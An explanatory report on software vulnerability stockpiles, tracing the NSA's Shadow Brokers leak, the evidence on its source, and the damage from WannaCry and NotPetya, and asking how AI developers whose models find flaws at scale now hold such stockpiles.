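# Theft and leaking of software vulnerability stockpiles, and the risk to AI developers

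## What a vulnerability stockpile is and who keeps one

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do something its owner did not intend to allow, such as reading another person's mail or running a program on a stranger's computer. A vulnerability stockpile is a collection of non-public vulnerabilities, or of code that exploits them, held by one organisation. The best-known stockpiles belonged to two American intelligence agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), both of which lost control of large parts of them in the 2010s. Companies that sell hacking tools also keep stockpiles, as do ordinary software makers, whose engineers work from private lists of bugs they have not yet fixed.

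AI developers are the newest holders of vulnerability stockpiles. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced the model Claude Mythos Preview. Since then, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them.

The definition applies regardless of why an organization keeps the flaws. A spy agency keeps them to use them, while a software maker keeps them because repairs take time, but a thief may want either collection.

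### The life of one flaw

Suppose 200,000 firms exchange invoices with a fictional program called Tallybook. Each invoice file begins with a number that gives the file's length. Tallybook does not check this number, so a false one makes it overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it should leave alone.

On 1 March a researcher notices that certain files crash the program Tallybook. Her note of this is a finding, which is a record of one suspected or confirmed vulnerability. Many crashes lead nowhere, but after three weeks of work she has a file that makes Tallybook run commands of her choosing. This file is an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. It still doesn't give her control of the whole machine, because the operating system confines Tallybook to a restricted area. To get out, she would need another exploit for a different flaw. An exploit chain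 is several exploits used in sequence to get through successive layers of protection.

Tallybook's maker does not know about this yet. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not released a patch for. The term also covers exploits that depend on such a vulnerability.

On 1 April the researcher reports the flaw to the software's maker rather than selling it or keeping it secret. She follows the custom of coordinated disclosure, which means she tells the maker privately and agrees to publish the details only after a set period. The maker's staff enter her report in their bug tracker and begin triage, checking whether the finding is real, new and serious. They write a fix, test it and release it on 20 June. For those 80 days, at least two parties have held a full description of an unfixed flaw that affects 200,000 firms. Real cases can take about as long. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman,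 2026) describes a flaw that researchers working with an OpenAI model found in PHP, the software behind around 70% of websites. A small group kept the flaw secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a fix that changed some 200 files, but news of it leaked just before the release.

The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on the machines that need it. Those machines remain unprotected during the gap, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Some firms will install the Tallybook patch that night, others in the autumn, and a few never. Delay isn't always negligence, because firms have so many flaws to patch. Hendrix and Faler report that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, and that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July. Bank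 of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. A run of outages in November, at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration among others, suggested that hurried patching was also breaking things.

At any point, someone else might have found the same flaw independently. This is called rediscovery, and how often it happens strongly affects whether keeping a flaw secret is defensible.

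### Who keeps flaws, and why

Intelligence agencies keep software flaws so they can get into computers and phones they couldn't otherwise access. Good encryption is hard to break, but an agency that controls the device can often read the message without breaking it. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* reports that the US government buys zero-days through a secret programme and also looks for its own. The paper describes an effort to intercept Windows crash reports as they crossed the internet, in the hope that a crash would point to an exploitable flaw. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least five zero-days. When Buchanan wrote, researchers found comparatively few zero-days each year, which gave agencies good reason to save them.

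Exploit contractors and brokers stockpile software flaws to sell. Contractors employ researchers to write exploits for government customers, while brokers buy from independent researchers and resell. d'Antoine (2026), who works in this trade at the security firm Margin Research, explains in *Introducing the Half-Day* that customers generally do not specify what they want and cannot inspect an exploit before paying for it. An exploit's value depends on the assumption that only the supplier and the customer know it exists. Unsold exploits therefore lose value over time, but suppliers must keep some in stock to have anything to offer.

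A surveillance vendor sells a finished product, usually spyware that a police officer can operate without knowing how the exploit inside it works. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, writes that governments turned to hacking tools when encryption kept them out of suspects' phones and computers. One patch can disable such a product, so a vendor needs replacement exploits in reserve. Ofonagoro also reports cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that technology companies could use AI to find and fix flaws first, leaving fewer for this market. If Green is right, the remaining exploits will presumably become more valuable to both customers and thieves.

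Software makers mostly hold flaws unwillingly. In May 2026 Microsoft managers told engineers that Mythos Preview had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in April in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. The model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. A bug tracker that holds such reports is useful to intruders as well as engineers, because a good report explains where the flaw is and how to trigger it.

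Most of the flaws that AI developers' models find are in other people's software, so the developers cannot release the fixes themselves. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024, and counts reports in single or double digits through most of 2025. Mythos Preview had found thousands by the time Anthropic announced it, with over 99% still unpatched, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, tells AI developers that take part as researchers to notify suppliers before they publish, so following its rules means keeping vulnerabilities secret for a time.

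Some of these findings now also pass through a government system. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse that collects flaws found by AI, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them on for repair. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, manage it, and participation is voluntary. A clearinghouse like this gathers reports from many companies in one place.

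### What a thief can take

Someone who breaks into an organisation that holds the Tallybook flaw might steal the record of the flaw, a working exploit, or the means of finding more flaws like it. These differ a lot in how soon the thief can use them and how long they stay useful.

A thief can use a working exploit the same day, without understanding it or spending the three weeks that the researcher did. The exploit stops working on each machine when the owner installs the patch, so it can remain useful on neglected computers for years after the patch is released. Buchanan points out that the NSA can still use a disclosed flaw against targets that fail to update, and so can a criminal. Nobody knows in advance when the patch will come. d'Antoine thinks the wait is getting shorter, and she calls an exploit a "half-day" if the software's maker is still unaware of the flaw but AI models are already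 searching that software heavily.

A thief who steals a bug record still has to write the exploit while the maker is writing the patch, and some records turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. But a stolen tracker may contain hundreds of records, and the thief can pick the best. AI is also reducing the work. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, who found that his AI agents could find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. This is one expert's experience with open-source software, where the agents could read the code. An exploit chain against a closed product, such as a phone, is much harder to build. Still, if a rough description can be enough, then even a bare list of bug titles is worth stealing, which was hardly true a few years ago.

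The means of finding more flaws can be people, software tools or a trained AI model. It takes longer to become useful than the other two parts of a stockpile, and no patch can make it useless. A model is the easiest form to copy, because its weights, the numbers that make it up, are enough to run it on suitable hardware. The weights may also contain expertise that used to be scattered. D'Antoine writes that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and train models on what they know. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* contrasts such a model with earlier leaks of government tools, which were one-time disclosures that defenders absorbed over a decade.

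A stolen model still loses value to a thief as models that anyone can download catch up with it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a model with public weights, to find new vulnerabilities.

### Use it or report it

Had an NSA analyst found the Tallybook flaw, the agency would have faced a choice between exploiting it and telling the maker. The US government has a formal procedure for that choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out how it works under the original charter of 2010:

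1. The agency sends a description of the flaw to a secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either course would affect their work.
3. If they cannot agree, a board votes. Its members come from bodies with offensive or defensive interests, among them the NSA, the CIA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.
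4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting it.

An agency need not submit a flaw to the board for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The first exemption is awkward because sellers ask for non-disclosure agreements when they want to offer the same zero-day to other customers. The exempt flaws therefore include those that other people are most likely to hold.

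The process was little used in its first years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and did so internally. The government acknowledged the VEP in 2014, after Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had long known of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, which officials denied. In a statement published as the White House's *Heartbleed* (2014), Daniel rejected "a huge stockpile of undisclosed vulnerabilities" as contrary to national security. Route Fifty's *Would the government have told us about Heartbleed?* (2014) quotes a passage in which he declined to give up using them altogether. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), the White House released a revised charter in 2017, after a group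 calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA tools and technology experts had demanded more openness. The charter describes disclosure as in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases".

Outsiders can check very little of this. The law, published on GovInfo, requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress each year how many flaws went to review, but the report is classified. The only public figures are on a single page, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations of flaws that the board had voted to keep in earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the 39 were patched.

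Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true in 2023, the board kept at most four, not counting exempt flaws. Outsiders cannot confirm this. The percentage also does not show the size of the stockpile, which depends on how many flaws the agencies kept in earlier years and still hold.

The case for keeping any vulnerability secret depends on an assumption that the NSA calls "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Buchanan describes it as an aspiration to secure communications against all interception except the kinds so difficult that only the United States can manage them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a flaw that can be exploited only with four acres of supercomputers, and saw no ethical or legal duty to patch it.

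Hayden's example is the favourable case, because a thief who learns of such a weakness still lacks the supercomputers to exploit it. With most software exploits, finding the flaw and writing the code are the hard parts, and the finished exploit is a file that runs on an ordinary laptop. "Nobody but us" can then fail because someone else discovers the flaw or copies the file. In *Heartbleed*, Daniel listed the questions he wanted agencies to answer before keeping a flaw, which include how likely someone else is to discover it but not how likely the agency is to lose its own copy.

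In 2017, Buchanan already thought the NOBUS era was quickly ending as adversaries grew more capable. In *After the Flood* (2026), Healey and Daniel argue that AI will soon find so many vulnerabilities that the process Daniel once defended must change.

### Thefts and leaks on the public record

"Known" is the year in which the public learned of the loss.

| Holder | Taken | Known | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|
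| Microsoft (bug database) | 2013 | 2017 | Outside intrusion |
| Mozilla (bug tracker) | 2014, perhaps 2013 | 2015 | Reused password |
| NSA (Shadow Brokers leak) | Not established | 2016 | Not established |
| Hacking Team (surveillance vendor) | 2015 | 2015 | Outside intrusion |
| NSA (tools reused by a Chinese group) | By 2016 | 2019 | Probably copied from an NSA attack |
| CIA (Vault 7) | 2016 | 2017 | Insider |
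| Trenchant (exploit contractor) | 2022–2025 | 2025 | Insider |
| F5 (network equipment maker) | By 2025 | 2025 | Outside intrusion |
| PHP maintainers and researchers | 2026 | 2026 | Premature publication |

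## The Shadow Brokers and the NSA's tools: what leaked and what is known of the source

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of stolen hacking tools. They claimed to have taken the tools from the Equation Group, a name the Russian security firm Kaspersky had given to a team of exceptionally skilled hackers. Many specialists already believed that team was the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO). Over the next eight months the Shadow Brokers gave away working exploits for firewalls, mail servers and Windows. Ten years later, the public doesn't know who they were or how the tools left the agency.

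### The releases

The group first posted two encrypted archives and gave away the password to one as a sample. According to Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware*, that archive contained almost 300 megabytes of exploits, tools and scripts for attacking firewalls, the devices that control traffic between a private network and the internet. The newest file dated from October 2013. Fortune (2016) listed the apparent targets as equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese company Topsec.

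Cisco examined the exploits for its own products and found that it had patched several of the flaws years earlier but had not known about one of them, as Schneier noted at the time in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (2016). The age of the files gave users only limited protection. Outsiders modified one Cisco exploit to work on newer versions of the software, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*.

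The group put the second archive up for auction and wanted a million bitcoins for it, worth about $576 million according to Symantec's *Equation* (2016). Losing bidders would not get their money back, and the group could end the auction whenever it chose. Hackett (2016) reported that, by 31 October, the auction had drawn 69 bids totalling just over two bitcoins, or about $1,400. No serious buyer would have accepted those terms, so the sale may have been meant more for publicity than for money.

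On 31 October, the Shadow Brokers published a list of servers that they said the Equation Group had broken into. After the auction failed, they offered the tools for direct sale, The Hacker News reported. In January 2017 they posted material to show that they had Windows exploits too, according to HSToday's *Shadow Brokers’ Latest Leak Could Have Come From Beyond NSA Staging Servers*.

On 8 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published the password to the second archive, which they had tried to sell for a million bitcoins. They released it in an open letter to President Trump, partly to protest his missile strike on a Syrian airfield. The archive contained tools for attacking mail servers.

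Six days later, the Shadow Brokers published "Lost in Translation", their most harmful release. It included a family of Windows exploits, among them EternalBlue, which the WannaCry and NotPetya attackers used within three months. It also included the software that NSA operators used once an exploit had let them in. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group's Post-Exploitation Dashboard* describes the main part, DanderSpritz, as a modular framework for staying on a machine, exploring it, moving to others nearby and avoiding antivirus software. Other files came from an actual operation, and Schneier's *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* identifies them as the working directory of an NSA analyst who was breaking into SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

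### How researchers tied the files to the NSA

The first archive contained many code names, such as EPICBANANA, that also appear in the documents the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The match proved little because, as Symantec pointed out, the names were already public, so a hoaxer could have copied them.

Kaspersky compared the leaked files with the Equation Group's known malware, looking for a shared trait that would be hard to fake. The malware relied heavily on two encryption algorithms, RC5 and RC6, which use a fixed constant in their calculations. Most public versions add this constant, but the Equation Group's version subtracted its negative, which gives the same result. Kaspersky found this variant in more than 300 of the leaked files and said it had seen it only in Equation Group malware. A reader objected in a comment under the article that a common compiler,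 the program that turns source code into machine code, makes the same substitution automatically. If so, the trait is less distinctive than Kaspersky thought.

Three days after Kaspersky's article, The Intercept's *The NSA Leak Is Real, Snowden Documents Confirm* provided better evidence. Its reporter, Sam Biddle, had a previously unpublished draft NSA manual from Snowden's collection. In it, the NSA instructed operators to track one malware program, SECONDDATE, with a particular 16-character string. The same string appeared throughout the leaked SECONDDATE code, and a forger without access to the manual could hardly have guessed it.

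The Shadow Brokers also knew about the people who had used the tools. In April 2017 they publicly identified Jake Williams, a security consultant who had written about them, as a former TAO hacker, which he had never disclosed. They gave technical details of operations he had carried out. Williams told the New York Times that they had "operational insight" that most of his TAO colleagues lacked. The newspaper's November 2017 investigation is available as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. An NSA spokesman told the newspaper's reporters that the agency could not comment on the Shadow Brokers.

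### The warning to Microsoft

By then the NSA had warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, which made it fairly plain that the tools belonged to the agency. The Washington Post's *NSA officials worried about the day EternalBlue would get loose*, by Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg, reports from former employees' accounts that EternalBlue was so powerful that some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about it. The agency went on using it for more than five years.

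Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* that officials told Microsoft about the flaw once they learned that the Shadow Brokers had the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers released the exploit on 14 April, so users had a month to install the patch before the exploit was public. But the NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, Goodin adds, and many organisations treated the patch as routine. There was a reason for discretion, since a prominent warning would have drawn other attackers' attention to the flaw.

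The date of the NSA's warning to Microsoft is not public. Schneier wrote that it came months before the exploit's release, which puts it at the start of 2017 or earlier. If the warning followed the January advertisement of Windows exploits, the NSA waited about five months after learning that somebody had some of its tools. If it came straight after the first release, Microsoft took seven months to produce a patch. The NSA may also have been slow to realise that the thief who had its firewall tools had its Windows tools too.

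Whichever timing is correct, the theft prompted the disclosure. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) criticizes the agency because it seems to have weighed disclosure properly only when it could no longer prevent the release. One can defend the NSA on its own "nobody but us" reasoning, since officials acted as soon as they learned they had lost exclusive control.

They learned it late, which weakens this defence. The Windows tools dated from around 2012 or 2013, so the thief may have had EternalBlue for years while the NSA still considered it secret. A Chinese group was using some NSA-linked exploits almost a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, according to Symantec research that The Hacker News reported in 2019. Officials also had reason to worry by the summer of 2015, when they discovered that a TAO employee had taken hacking tools out of the agency.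 It is not public whether EternalBlue was among them, but the NSA kept using the exploit.

In May 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2017) that exploits in government hands had leaked repeatedly. He compared the loss to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

### A hacked server

How the files left the NSA and who published them are separate questions, though much of the argument about the Shadow Brokers treats them as one. For example, Russian intelligence could have published files that a careless employee had exposed.

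The earliest theory was that the group had broken into a staging server, a computer that NSA hackers control and where they leave tools for use in an attack, but that has no visible connection to the agency. Several experts took this view within days of the first release, and Schneier still held it about the firewall tools in May 2017. In September 2016 Reuters reported, in an article carried by Fortune (2016), that the officials leading the FBI's investigation had discounted both a leaker like Snowden and a break-in at NSA headquarters. They were examining a possibility related to the staging-server theory, that an operative had used the tools on a remote computer and mistakenly left them there.

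This theory fits the first archive well, since an operator would put firewall exploits and the scripts to run them on such a machine. But it fits the later releases badly. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article describes PowerPoint presentations and other files that nobody would need during an attack, and Schneier thought that the SWIFT files came from an internal NSA computer connected to the internet. The Windows files also lacked identifying information that the firewall and mail-server files shared, which made Schneier almost certain that the material came from several places within the NSA.

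### An insider

By 2017 investigators suspected a disgruntled insider and had contacted several former NSA employees, according to IBTimes UK, which cited the news site CyberScoop. The NSA gave polygraph tests, suspended people and asked some TAO staff to hand in their passports. It focused on the few who had worked at both TAO and the CIA, because one person might have been behind both agencies' losses. None of this is evidence that an insider was responsible, since the NSA would have had to check its staff in any case.

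The leaked files are somewhat better evidence of an insider. They include three complete "ops disks", TAO's name for its tool kits, which an employee could have carried out on a thumb drive. Williams thought that whoever wrote about his operations was either a well-placed insider or had stolen a lot of operational data, but the second possibility doesn't require an insider. ITPro's *Was an insider behind the NSA hack?* reports a linguistic analysis of the group's strange broken English by a researcher named Aragon, who concluded that the author was probably a native speaker of American English inserting random mistakes. The same article says a former NSA analyst told the security researcher Matt Suiche of a theory that the "group" was one person. A foreign intelligence service could hire a fluent writer, so the language is weak evidence of who took the files.

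Schneier doubted that the source was a whistleblower. The files were about three years old when published, whereas whistleblowers such as Snowden published soon after collecting their material. Whistleblowers also chose documents that exposed a policy, while the Shadow Brokers mostly published code. If the source was a mole working for a foreign state, Schneier guessed, the NSA must have caught the mole before August 2016, because no intelligence service would publish an agent's material while the agent was still in danger.

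### Russian intelligence

American officials strongly believed that Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. They pointed to the way the group spread its releases over many months, much as Russian hackers had done with stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016. The first release came while the US government was deciding how to respond to that hack, and could have been a warning against retaliation. Snowden and Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, also suspected Russia.

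Schneier also suspected Russia, by process of elimination. He reasoned that the culprit had to be able to hack the NSA and willing to publish what it found. Israel and France had the skill but would not want to anger the United States, while North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill. That left Russia and China, and China was then trying to improve relations with the United States.

He also gave the main objection, which is that the tools were worth far more to Russia if kept secret. Russia could have used them against other countries or to recognise NSA intrusions in its own networks, and publication ended much of that. The group's apparent indifference to this loss seemed to Schneier more typical of a lone hacker. A government might accept the loss to embarrass the NSA, but only if it valued the embarrassment very highly.

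No public forensic evidence settles the matter. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Brief Key Cyber Related Court Cases* (2018) lists the indictment of Russian officers for the Democratic Party hack, but lists no case against anyone for publishing the NSA's tools. Aitel had become less certain by 2019, when he said that "anything could be true".

### Two men who took files home

Prosecutors won convictions against Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, who had removed large amounts of NSA material, but charged neither with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

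Martin, a contractor, worked for at least seven companies between 1993 and 2016 and began taking classified material home in the late 1990s, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, which summarises his plea agreement. Prosecutors alleged that he had taken about 50 terabytes of data and charged him with 20 counts of wilfully retaining national defence information without permission. He pleaded guilty to one count, Fox News reported, and was sentenced to nine years in prison in July 2019.

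Two Twitter messages connected Martin with the Shadow Brokers. Someone using his account asked researchers at Kaspersky to arrange a conversation with "Yevgeny", presumably the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky. The next message read "Shelf life, three weeks". According to press reports quoted in emptywheel's *Twitter Only Had SMS 2FA When Hal Martin's Twitter Account DMed Kaspersky* (2019), the messages arrived on 13 August 2016, half an hour before the Shadow Brokers' first release. Ars Technica's *Kaspersky Blew Whistle On NSA Hacking Tool Hoarder* dates the first message to 15 August but gives the same half-hour interval. Kaspersky passed the messages to the US government.

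A federal judge's opinion of December 2018 shows that investigators took Martin's messages seriously. They told the court that the messages came only hours before someone advertised stolen government records online, and that Martin would have had access to the same information. According to emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019), his lawyer, Jim Wyda, later seemed to accept that Martin had sent the messages but denied that he was proposing a sale. The blog had earlier raised the possibility that someone else had taken over Martin's poorly protected account.

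Martin cannot have been the only person behind the Shadow Brokers. FBI agents searched his home on 27 August 2016, and the group posted again the next day, according to emptywheel's *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* (2018). It was still posting in October 2017, when he had been in custody for more than a year. But someone could have stolen the files from him. His collection contained much of what the Shadow Brokers had, though a collection that large would probably overlap with any theft from TAO. Officials did not believe that he had deliberately supplied the group, and they never found proof that he had shared the material with anyone, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019).

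Pho was a TAO developer, and the account of how thieves could have reached his files is clearer. He took highly classified material home from 2010 until March 2015 and was sentenced to 66 months in prison for wilful retention, according to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. Prosecutors said his actions had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. Neither their announcement nor the one about Martin's sentence mentions the Shadow Brokers.

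Pho had Kaspersky's antivirus program on his home computer. emptywheel's *18 USC 793e in the Time of Shadow Brokers and Donald Trump* compares two versions of what happened next. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that the program had detected NSA tools on the computer, and that Russian hackers then targeted the machine and stole the tools. Kaspersky replied that its program had copied some NSA files but that the company had deleted the most interesting parts. It added that Pho had switched the program off for a time and installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which put a backdoor on the computer. Any intruder who found the backdoor could have taken the files. Kaspersky had an obvious interest in this version, but in both versions outsiders could have obtained the tools.

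The dates of the leaked files don't perfectly fit either man as the source. None of the files is later than 2013, but Pho kept taking material until 2015 and Martin until 2016. A thief who copied either man's full collection after he stopped adding to it would probably have found newer tools. The thief may have copied the files earlier, or may never have published the newer ones.

The closest thing to official confirmation came in late 2021. Sue Gordon, formerly the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that employees had taken TAO tools home in two separate incidents. The Shadow Brokers, whom they described as having ties to Russian intelligence, eventually obtained some of these tools. Gordon was in a position to know, so their account carries more weight than outside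 speculation, but she and Rosenbach did not explain how the files reached the group. They also did not name the employees, whom the blog emptywheel identifies as Pho and Martin. The blog had also heard that the range of files required at least one more source.

The files therefore seem most likely to have come from more than one source, including home computers and, for the firewall tools, perhaps a staging server. Russian involvement in the publication is plausible, but the public evidence for it is circumstantial.

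### What the files can and cannot establish

The main discovery about the leak since 2024 is its connection to a previously unknown sabotage operation. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes software from 2005 that secretly altered the results of high-precision engineering and physics calculations. The software's name appears in the April 2017 release, in a list that told NSA operators how to react to other hackers' software on a target machine. The files have not revealed who leaked them, and prosecutors have still not publicly charged anyone with supplying them.

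Leaked files are good evidence of what an organisation had. If nobody altered the dates, the newest date in a set also shows the earliest that someone could have finished copying it. The copying could have happened years later, however, if the thief used an old disk. The published files do not show how much the thief took, because the Shadow Brokers chose what to release.

How the files got out is harder to determine, because a copied tool is the same whether it came from a server, a thumb drive or a home computer. De Tomas Colatin reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency considered the files' origin as difficult to establish as the attackers' identity. The NSA has records that outsiders lack, and could work out from the files which of its servers someone had compromised. Even then, Schneier notes, it would know only what the intruder could have taken from those servers.

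## WannaCry and NotPetya: measuring the damage from one leaked exploit

Most of the measurable harm from the Shadow Brokers' releases came from one exploit, EternalBlue. Attackers built it into two pieces of malware, WannaCry in May 2017 and NotPetya in June, which disrupted hospitals, ports and vaccine production. The most widely repeated estimates put their combined cost at $14 billion. The evidence for that total is weak, and neither attack depended on the leak alone.

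### What the leaked tools did

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers over a network. An attacker who sent a machine certain malformed messages could run code on it without a password or any action by its user. Many Windows computers had SMB switched on by default.

The same release included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that an attacker could install once EternalBlue had worked. It waited for instructions and ran whatever software the attacker sent next. CyberScoop's *Leaked NSA tools, now infecting over 200,000 machines, will be weaponized* repeats a description of it as a "loading dock for extra malware". DoublePulsar was hard to notice because it wrote no files to disk.

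The two tools suited a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Much other malware spreads only when somebody opens an attachment, but a worm carrying EternalBlue could infect any unpatched machine it could reach over a network. Each infected machine then attacked others. NSA operators had presumably used the exploit against chosen targets, but nothing in it limited other users to chosen targets.

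Microsoft released its patch, MS17-010, on 14 March 2017, 31 days before the leak. WannaCry began on 12 May, 28 days after the leak, and NotPetya on 27 June. Most Windows users therefore had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya. Microsoft did not release a free patch for Windows XP and other retired versions until 13 May, when WannaCry was already spreading.

### Infections before WannaCry

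Criminals started using the tools within days. CyberScoop reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont put a deliberately vulnerable computer online and attackers infected it within 15 minutes.

Several firms tried to count the machines infected with DoublePulsar, which was possible because the backdoor answered certain network messages in a recognisable way. Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) describes the usual method. The firm searched the internet for computers that accepted outside connections on port 445, the SMB port, and found about 5.5 million. It then ran a detection script from the security company Countercept on each one. BinaryEdge, a Swiss firm, used the same script, according to Silicon UK. The highest count comes from Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

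| Date (2017) | Source of count | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 April | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 24 April | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |
| 26 April | BinaryEdge | Over 344,000 |
| Before 12 May | Check Point Research | Over 400,000 |

Much of the variation is real growth. BinaryEdge's count rose by 72% between a Friday and the following Monday, so a three-day-old figure was already badly out of date. Scans are also slow, and Below0Day's first, which took more than 11 hours, would have missed any machine infected after it was checked.

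On 21 April, BinaryEdge found almost twice as many infections as Below0Day with the same script. Growth cannot explain the difference; the two firms probably reached different sets of machines or scanned at different hours. iTnews' *Leaked NSA backdoor spreads throughout the world* reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group found 42,000 infections among the first 1.5 million machines he scanned and projected about 140,000 for the whole internet. He soon raised his estimate to between 200,000 and 300,000. Check Point's figure of over 400,000 fits the trend, but it deserves less confidence than the BinaryEdge series because Check Point doesn't describe the scan behind it.

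None of these scans could reach computers behind a firewall, so they may have missed many infections inside company networks. The number of infections is also a poor measure of harm, since a backdoor may sit unused. Check Point did not know whether one attacker or several had installed the backdoors.

The scans are better evidence of how slowly people installed the patch. Tentler estimated that attackers had infected about 20% of the vulnerable machines he could reach. If he was right about that and the number of infections, between 1 million and 1.5 million exposed computers still lacked the patch six weeks after Microsoft released it. SC Magazine described all 5.2 million machines with port 445 open as vulnerable, but many of them presumably had the patch.

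### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. On 12 May it spread worldwide in a few hours. The usual estimates of its reach are more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries (National Audit Office, *Investigation*, 2017) and 300,000 in 150 countries (DW, *'Highly likely' North Korea link to WannaCry*).

WannaCry would have reached more machines without the kill switch its makers left in it. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. The address did not exist until Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, registered it on the evening of the outbreak.

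Hutchins could then count the copies that contacted him. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) gives 416,989 connections by 19 May, excluding visits from ordinary web browsers. His public graph ran higher because curious people had started visiting the address. Nearly all the filtered connections came from infections that the kill switch had stopped, so the count measures how far WannaCry continued to spread, not how many computers lost their files.

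The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, made the most careful study of WannaCry's effects in one place. It found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. At 34 trusts, it locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 603 other health organisations, including 595 GP practices.

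NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and used the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate that the total was above 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Nobody collected figures on cancelled GP appointments or diverted ambulances. Officials told the auditors that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom, and the Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost.

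The auditors also found that the victims could have protected themselves fairly easily. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April. Most of the infected devices ran unpatched copies of Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Only a minority ran the retired Windows XP, which many people blamed at the time. Even an unpatched trust would have been safe if it had managed its firewalls properly. But the department had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

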